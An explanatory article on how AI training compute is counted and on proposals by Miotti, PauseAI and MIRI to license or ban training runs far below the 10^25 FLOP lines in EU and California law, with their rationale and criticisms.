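# Proposals to Cap or License AI Training Far Below 10^25 FLOP

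## How training compute is counted and where the legal lines stand

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since 2023, lawmakers have used it to decide which models a rule should cover. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. The best-known thresholds in force are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California. Some AI safety advocates and treaty drafters want a far lower threshold, somewhere between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, and much stricter rules, under which training a model above the threshold would require a licence or be banned.

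Advocates of a low cap argue that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP or more takes effect only after dangerous systems exist, and that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less and less compute. Critics reply that a threshold well below 10^25 would cover many harmless projects and that no authority could enforce it. Some who share the advocates' fears would still choose a higher cap or a different trigger. Each step in the exponent multiplies the compute by ten, so 10^26 FLOP is 100,000 times as much as 10^21.

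### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. People often confuse FLOP, the number of operations, with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the speed of a chip. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

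For language models there is a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the operations that relate tokens to one another in long texts. Heim and Koessler do not think the exact method is critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year.

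DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful example because its developer published both inputs to the formula, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's line. The model has 671 billion parameters in all, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well above the line.

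A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of their capacity that the run used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators require developers to report estimates from both methods. A wide gap between the two would be a reason to investigate.

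There is less agreement on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large training run, because the known statistical laws relate performance to pre-training compute, later fine-tuning usually adds only around 1 percent (14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and many different companies may fine-tune the same model. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Developers have since devoted a larger share of compute to post-training, the training that follows the first large run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on it. Post-training can also improve performance out of proportion to the compute it uses, and Heim and Koessler report estimates that the gains can be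 worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model whose FLOP count is under a legal threshold can therefore perform like one well above it.

### Known models on the scale

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gives parameter and token counts for a family of models, so the formula works for them as it does for DeepSeek-V3. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the Austrian regulator RTR's figure of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta's published numbers (405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens) give the same result. OpenAI and xAI have not published totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4, so the figures for those two are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of training runs.

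| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or legal line | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10^21 | GPT-3, smaller version with 1.3 billion parameters | 2020 | Formula, OpenAI's figures |
| 10^23 | European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model | 2025 | Commission guidelines |
| 3.15 × 10^23 | GPT-3, full version with 175 billion parameters | 2020 | Formula, OpenAI's figures |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Formula, DeepSeek's figures |
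| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 2024 | AI Act, Article 51(2) |
| about 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Epoch AI estimate |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | RTR, in Digital Magazin |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Statute |
| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | July 2025 | Epoch AI estimate |

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP falls between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and one of 10^21 falls below a 1.3-billion-parameter language model from 2020. Training compute for the largest models grew about 24-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, which fits the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler describe. At that pace the largest runs grow tenfold about every 20 months, so a threshold that covered only the leading models when legislators chose it soon covers many others. The largest runs have probably grown since Grok 4. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed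 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models near 10^27, though he was arguing against a 10^25 threshold at the time and the developers have not confirmed the number.

### Why regulators use the count

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and it works tolerably well for general ability. Erben and colleagues show across 231 language models that those trained with more compute tend to predict text better. The link is much weaker for any single task, and compute does not reliably predict whether a given model will be good at it.

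Heim and Koessler concede that tests of a model's capabilities are a better proxy for risk than its FLOP count, but those tests can't be run until there is a model. A developer can estimate training compute during planning, since it must decide how many chips to commit and for how long. Erben and colleagues think a company typically knows that a run will cross a threshold one to three weeks before final pre-training begins. Licensing or forbidding training, as opposed to release, requires a measure that is available before training starts, and few others are.

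Outsiders can also check the count, at least in principle. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the model or the data. However, Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities, but this advantage shrinks as the threshold is lowered.

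### The lines in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes in Article 51(2) that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them is classified as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines.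 None of these duties requires a provider to get permission before training a model.

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Erben and colleagues had already recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

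The EU also has a much lower threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, which include an annex on training compute, the European Commission (2025) treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The working paper had set the figure at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission describes 10^23 as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset; by the formula, that means almost 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Its experts worked from eight reference models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

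This lower figure is an indicator, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. A model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its training took, while a versatile model below the figure can count. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

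California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The state does not approve models in advance. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the same 10^26 threshold with a cost threshold of $100 million. Pistillo and colleagues note that it would also have covered fine-tuned versions above 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

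In October 2023, US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### What a threshold can trigger

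The compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, and the legislator decides what legal effect the rule has on them. Under a notification duty, the developer tells the government that a model exists or is planned and can then carry on. An evaluation duty goes further by requiring the developer to test the model and address what the tests find. A prior licence requirement bars the developer from proceeding until an authority agrees, while a ban does not allow for approval at all.

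EU law requires notification and evaluation for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The closest thing to a licence among recent American bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release or face daily fines. This duty applies to deployment, when the company has already trained the model and holds it on its servers.

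Other proposals in Washington would give the government strong powers without setting a FLOP threshold. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the Frontier Act, which would scale its audits to a company's revenue and resources and let the commerce secretary suspend development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". It also lists a planned bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence, which they define by what a system can do. Such a ban leaves open who decides that a system will qualify, and at what stage of training. A FLOP cap would settle this in advance, but it relies on a rough proxy for what a system can do.

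Low compute thresholds have precedents. The Commission's 10^23 FLOP lies within the range that the treaty drafts propose, as did the American reporting threshold for biological models. The EU figure brings paperwork, and much higher thresholds have met fierce resistance when the duties looked heavier. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's complaint that this threshold would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley. Under the draft, the government could block a model only through a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework behind the draft also sets financial tests, covering only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1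 billion in yearly AI research spending. If the bill keeps those tests, it would affect few startups soon, whatever the FLOP figure.

The low-line proposals differ from most of the academic work on thresholds because they change both the compute threshold and what developers must do once they cross it. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter for deciding where to look, and then to set the developer's obligations after closer evaluation. They accept precautionary measures based on the FLOP count alone, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A licensing band, the range below a cap in which training needs approval or supervision, can still work this way, because an official examines the project before deciding. A cap prohibits training above the line based on the FLOP count alone, so even a harmless project is barred unless the drafters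 wrote an exemption for it.

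## What the low-threshold proposals would license or ban

Three published treaty drafts would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. A fourth proposal would cap training at 10^25 FLOP but require approval for much smaller models. Campaigners and researchers wrote all four, and no government has adopted any of them.

The earliest proposal, from November 2023, is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023). It proposed a cap at 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21 FLOP. Andrea Miotti was then at Conjecture, an AI company in London. PauseAI (2024) is a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to the training of more powerful models. Its proposal is dated 9 October 2024, and its website still carried that version in May 2026.

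The other two texts are closely related. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The book's website carries a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months after the book came out, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a reworked version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the website draft's numbers and most of its wording but gives the main decisions to the United States and China.

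### What the caps prohibit

Article II of Miotti's treaty would require states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of training compute, so a system that reached human level with 10^22 FLOP would also be illegal. The treaty has no test for human-level performance, though, and the FLOP count would determine whether most projects were legal.

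The website draft and the MIRI agreement both ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. They also include a general ban on developing ASI, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

A paragraph in the definitions ties the general ban to the training limits by requiring the other states to assume that a developer who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. Article XII allows states to respond to such attempts with sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. A laboratory that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 took, would be in the same legal position as one openly working on superintelligence. The wording could also cover an unapproved run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Any response would still have to be "necessary and proportionate",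 so an air strike over a small unlicensed run would be hard to justify.

The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. His treaty has no rule for converting between formats. If a regulator converted by the number of bits, the cap would be 2 × 10^24 16-bit operations, twice the stated figure. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's count.

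The draft treaty's broad definition of a training run covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), self-play and large searches for good training settings, as long as the process changes the model's parameters. However, Article IV applies its limits to each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A hundred post-training runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each would come close to 10^24 in total, and none would need approval. The draft leaves much of the detail to an annex, and a final treaty would probably deal with this there.

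PauseAI words its cap as a condition. States should allow the training of general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" only if their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of these criteria:

- It has more than 10^12 parameters.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP.
- Its developers or regulators expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

Nobody knows how to give such a guarantee, so the condition works as a ban for now. PauseAI accepts that the ban may be permanent, because there may be no way to make AI safe.

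The compute criterion in PauseAI's cap on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would also cover a repeat of GPT-4's own training run, which Epoch AI estimates took about twice the 10^25 FLOP limit. The parameter criterion adds little for models that use all their parameters for each token, because one with a trillion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens, roughly a ninth of the data that DeepSeek used for V3. It matters for models that, like V3, use only some of their parameters for each token. If V3 had a trillion parameters in total and still used 37 billion at a time, its training would take the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but PauseAI's cap would apply.

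The criterion based on expected capabilities could stop much smaller training runs, and it is the hardest to apply. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on what a system can do, but they rejected it because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. Under PauseAI's text, officials would have to make that prediction for every general-purpose model that might compete with GPT-4.

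### Models that already exist

Miotti's draft is by far the harshest on existing models because it bans possession and use, with no exception for systems that predate the treaty. GPT-4 was eight months old when he published the draft and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had used 20 times the training compute the cap allows. If states had ratified the text, OpenAI would have had to withdraw the model and could not have kept a copy. The same rule would now apply to anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B.

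The MIRI agreement lets people go on using existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 of these by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them for download, and the drafters see no feasible way to stop people from running those copies, but they think states can prevent large modifications. The agreement therefore treats any further training of an existing model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP.

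That limit is about 3 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and Scher and colleagues put R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If post-training made up 20 percent of that total, as in the estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, R1's post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or eight times the limit. Under the agreement, DeepSeek could have kept offering V3 but could not have turned it into R1.

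Article IV also applies the 10^23 FLOP limit to "any post-training run", although Scher and colleagues explain that they meant it for models created before the agreement. A developer that trained a new model with the full 10^24 FLOP could therefore use at most 10^23 FLOP in any later run to refine it.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a cap below the level of existing technology. Its limits obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Miotti's treaty is closer to that precedent than Scher and colleagues' own, because it would take models out of service. Their treaty would keep today's strongest models running in inspected data centres and stop developers from training successors.

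### Getting permission below the cap

Miotti proposes regulation without licensing for systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty does not require permission before training starts. Anyone developing or using a system in this range would have to show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Each state would write its own rules.

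The band is still very broad because it covers use as well as development. It includes the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It would also include a shop that used a model of that size to answer customers' questions, unless its government exempted small users.

The later drafts raise the lower limit to 10^22 FLOP and introduce advance approval. The website version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, requires a state to report each planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, though a state can appeal against excessive delay. The agency must keep information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

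Scher and colleagues replaced this with a stricter procedure. Their agreement creates a Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists under a Director-General. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, Article IV sets out the following steps:

1. **Declaration.** Before training begins, the state where the run will take place reports it to the Technical Body. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
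2. **Review.** The Technical Body's staff examine the material at the training facility or over a secure connection, with a log of who has looked at what. They can refuse the run if they do not get enough access to the data. They also agree in advance on small changes that the developer may make during training.
3. **Approval.** Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the facility, must both approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and they may not take data or storage devices away.
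4. **Monitoring.** The Technical Body can follow the run and ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages, as well as the finished version. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can pause that run or every run of the same kind.
5. **Testing.** After training, Article XIII allows the Technical Body to test the model. The results help it decide whether the thresholds still make sense.

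A state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it. The run can resume only if the Technical Body agrees.

The requirement for American and Chinese approval applies in every member country. A French company training a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP would need signatures from inspectors of two foreign governments, and Article IV sets no deadline for signing. Both governments would also receive the Technical Body's information about the run. Scher and colleagues include safeguards against unauthorised disclosure of the training data, but a company might still hesitate to show its entire code and dataset to inspectors from a country where its competitors are based.

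The list of approved methods is also new. Under it, a developer in the licensing band could not use a more efficient training technique, even one it had invented, until the Technical Body approved it. This supports the agreement's separate restrictions on AI research.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, running at half capacity with 8-bit numbers, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Neither text would let anyone keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The book appears to propose a limit of eight, because a footnote to the definitions in the If Anyone Builds It draft describes a limit, seemingly the 16 chips, as twice the one the book calls clearly safe. Eight chips would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24 by the same calculation.

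All three treaties are less strict about small training runs. The website draft and the MIRI agreement explicitly allow training below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval. Miotti's treaty imposes no requirements below 10^21 FLOP but lets states add their own.

The texts also differ on exemptions. The website draft and the MIRI agreement allow them for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for training runs above the cap. PauseAI's ban does not cover narrow systems, and Miotti's proposal has no such exemption.

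### What a billion parameters means in FLOP

PauseAI sets its lower threshold for licensing by model size. New training runs "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)" would need approval from an international agency. The figure is an example, but the proposal gives no other number for this threshold.

Parameters alone do not determine training compute, because the formula C = 6 × N × D also depends on the amount of data. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a billion parameters would then train on 20 billion tokens:

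6 × 10^9 × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

A single A100 chip at full speed performs that many operations in less than five days. That amount is about an eighth of the compute at which Miotti's regulation begins and about an eightieth of MIRI's lower limit.

Developers often train small models on far more data, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards and additional training still improves it. With 9 trillion tokens the same model would take:

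6 × 10^9 × (9 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 450 times as much compute for a model of the same size, and it falls within the licensing bands of all the treaty drafts. A one-billion-parameter model enters Miotti's band at about 170 billion training tokens and MIRI's at about 1.7 trillion.

A parameter threshold is both too strict and too lenient as a substitute for a compute threshold. A student who used one chip to train a model slightly over the billion-parameter limit would need the approval of an international agency. A company could train a model with 900 million parameters on 17 trillion tokens, using about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, without needing approval for the training. The company would still need PauseAI's agency to test the model for dangerous capabilities and approve its deployment, which would catch some of these cases.

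The number of parameters has one practical advantage, since anyone who has the model can count them. Inspectors can't work out training compute from the finished model alone, so they would need the developer's records or data on its chips. PauseAI does not give this advantage as its reason.

### Who can change the numbers

Every treaty draft allows officials or states to change the thresholds, and that power may matter more in the long run than the initial figures. Miotti's treaty provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, but it has no voting rule for the conference. He expects the thresholds to fall as methods improve. The treaty also obliges states to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would then adjust both thresholds. The agency could also lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence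 safely.

The two later drafts add an emergency power. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size threshold for chip clusters, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the consent of an Executive Council.

In the If Anyone Builds It draft, this council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council hold seats by right, and the other ten members serve two-year terms. If the council doesn't reach consensus on a threshold change within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough. No member has a veto, so the council could lower the cap even if both the United States and China voted against it.

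Scher and colleagues limit the council to those two countries at first and require them to agree. They acknowledge that other powerful states will join only if it suits their interests, and they leave additional seats to negotiation. If the Director-General lowered the cap to 10^23 FLOP in an emergency, it would return to 10^24 after 30 days unless both governments consented to the change.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the rules from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes the cap harder to lower. If new training methods made 10^24 FLOP dangerous, one government that disagreed or saw an advantage in delay could block a lower cap. The website draft avoids this problem by using a majority vote, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting a system in which smaller countries could outvote it.

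Amending the articles follows a different procedure. Under the website draft, every member state must normally accept an amendment, but one that the council recommends passes unless a member objects within 90 days. Under the MIRI agreement, the consent of the council's members is enough. Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A country could leave with 12 months' notice and would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

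Scher and colleagues call their figures a "best guess" that needs further study, and they suggest that the final numbers might not appear in the main agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, repeats all three thresholds. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt them in one step. It describes a path on which the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin to track chips within their own borders. Later they would notify each other of major training runs. Finally, they would negotiate limits on training, which could differ from MIRI's thresholds.

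PauseAI has no procedure for changing its figures. It calls for an international agency and a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations, but it also urges individual countries, especially the United States, to act without waiting for a treaty. A government that followed this advice would presumably set and revise the thresholds through its own legislation.

| Date | Author | Cap | Licensing band | Who can change the number | Status |
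|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Miotti | 10^24 FLOP, including possession and use | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP; regulation without a prior permit | Yearly conference of states reviews it; a future agency adjusts it | Model treaty, not adopted |
| October 2024 | PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4, unless safety can be guaranteed | From about 1 billion parameters; agency approval | No procedure | Campaign proposal, same version online in May 2026 |
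| September 2025 | If Anyone Builds It | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | From 10^22 FLOP up to the cap; 30 days' silence counts as approval | Director-General for 30 days, then a majority of a 15-member council | Model treaty, not adopted |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | From 10^22 FLOP up to the cap; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China jointly | Model treaty, not adopted; MIRI repeated the numbers in May 2026 |

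## The argument for stopping before dangerous systems exist

The drafters of the 10^24 FLOP caps want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, even if that means banning runs smaller than those behind models already in use. The team that wrote the MIRI agreement explains its choice of numbers in a separate post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Its argument has five steps:

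1. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.
2. Once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to contain.
3. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train one.
4. A line that is too high could cost far more than a line that is too low.
5. The line should therefore be below the compute of today's leading models.

### Testing a model before it exists

Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, argues that they are unreliable even then. They check for particular abilities in particular scenarios, and nobody has a complete list of either. People regularly discover new abilities in models that millions already use. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute thresholds because tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that no one has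 thought of.

These criticisms show that a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous, but not that a FLOP count is better at picking out dangerous models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, further removed from it than capabilities are. They argue against letting compute thresholds directly decide high-stakes questions, which is what a cap does. The advocates answer that the FLOP count is the only one of these measures available before training.

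Developers can test intermediate versions of a model while training continues, and the MIRI agreement would let its Technical Body do the same. This helps if warning signs appear well before the danger does, but if the two appear together, the intermediate version being tested is already dangerous.

### Containing a model after training

Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI agreement, argued in August 2026 that governments should not count on containing a dangerous model. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). To stop people from using such a model, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy.

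Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because a company could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training produces many copies because developers spread the work over many chips and save the model at intervals. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem and rates the creation of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

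He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A system that automated AI research would qualify even if it were harmless in itself, because running it could produce better training methods. Under this definition, danger begins at a lower level of compute than it would if only superintelligence counted. The boundary is also harder to find, since many useful models speed up research a little.

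Barnett's point about deletion is strongest for agreements between rivals. A national regulator could seize a company's servers and accept a small risk that a copy had escaped, but the suspicion of a hidden copy might be enough to restart the race between the United States and China. Governments could still try to control how models are run, by detecting forbidden uses or verifying that chips run only approved models, but Barnett expects this to be much harder than restricting training and possibly too hard.

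### What scaling laws can forecast

If researchers could calculate how much compute makes a model dangerous, governments could set the limit just below that amount. The closest they have is a scaling law, a statistical relationship between pre-training compute and a model's loss.

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(p). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, which would fall to 0.69 if the probability were always one half. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as compute grows. Companies use relationships like this to forecast a large model's loss from small experimental runs.

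A regulator needs to know what a model can do, such as whether it could design a pathogen or do the work of an AI researcher. MIRI mentions two ways to infer such abilities from a model's loss. One is to estimate how low the loss must fall before people can no longer tell the model's output from a human's. The other is to relate loss or compute to scores on standard tests, which works only if the tests resemble real work. MIRI considers such tests notoriously difficult to make.

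Scaling laws also hold only for fixed training methods and data quality. A curve fitted to one year's models will overestimate the compute the next year's models need for the same loss. MIRI concedes that the forecasts might become reliable if a halt stopped progress on methods and data. Some of the uncertainty would then be temporary, and negotiators could start with a cautious limit and adjust it as the forecasts improved. At present, scaling laws support the claim that more compute makes models more capable, but they do not establish how much compute makes a model dangerous.

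Miotti bases his 10^24 FLOP cap on other evidence. He cites a 1998 paper by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimates suggested that computers would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. He adds that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and that prominent developers expected human-level AI within a few years. These are reasons to expect powerful AI soon, but none of them leads to a figure of 10^24. Processing power is a speed, so it gives a total number of operations only once someone specifies the running time. GPT-4's training compute was already well above the proposed cap. Miotti's remaining reason is the practical one that the cap would not affect most AI development, which uses far less than 10^24 FLOP.

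### Choosing which mistake to risk

MIRI wants the threshold to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. Setting it too low would sacrifice "a huge amount of value", while setting it too high could allow someone to train a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify their proposed agreement, despite the drawbacks they list, including lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead.

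A limit set too low would also be easier for governments to correct than one set too high, because they could raise it later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes how a treaty could raise the limit in stages, each time the parties meet an agreed condition. If the limit is too high and someone trains an uncontrollable system, governments may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

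A low cap may be harder to undo than this suggests. Finke warns that some groups might work to keep the limits even after safe development became possible. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could block an increase on its own. If better AI would have led to new medicines, raising the cap later would not help the patients who died in the meantime. The comparison still favours caution if one mistake could kill everyone, but a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will give these losses more weight.

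MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to slam on the brakes. Scher (2025) used the same image in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The analogy is a good argument for stopping soon, but it does not explain why the cap should be below the compute used to train existing models, because developers have already gone past 10^24 FLOP and MIRI thinks the leading models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense".

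MIRI relies on two further claims for that step. The first is that leading models seemed close to some dangerous abilities when it wrote the post, and companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The second is that better methods would make future models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than today's, perhaps much more. MIRI assumed that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, so it wanted a cap that would still be low enough by then.

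The post also considers the stricter goal of stopping any new model from surpassing those that exist when the agreement begins. Someone worried about job losses might want this, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI's own goal is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes the danger begins well above today's capabilities but does not know how far above, so it recommends staying below today's level as a precaution.

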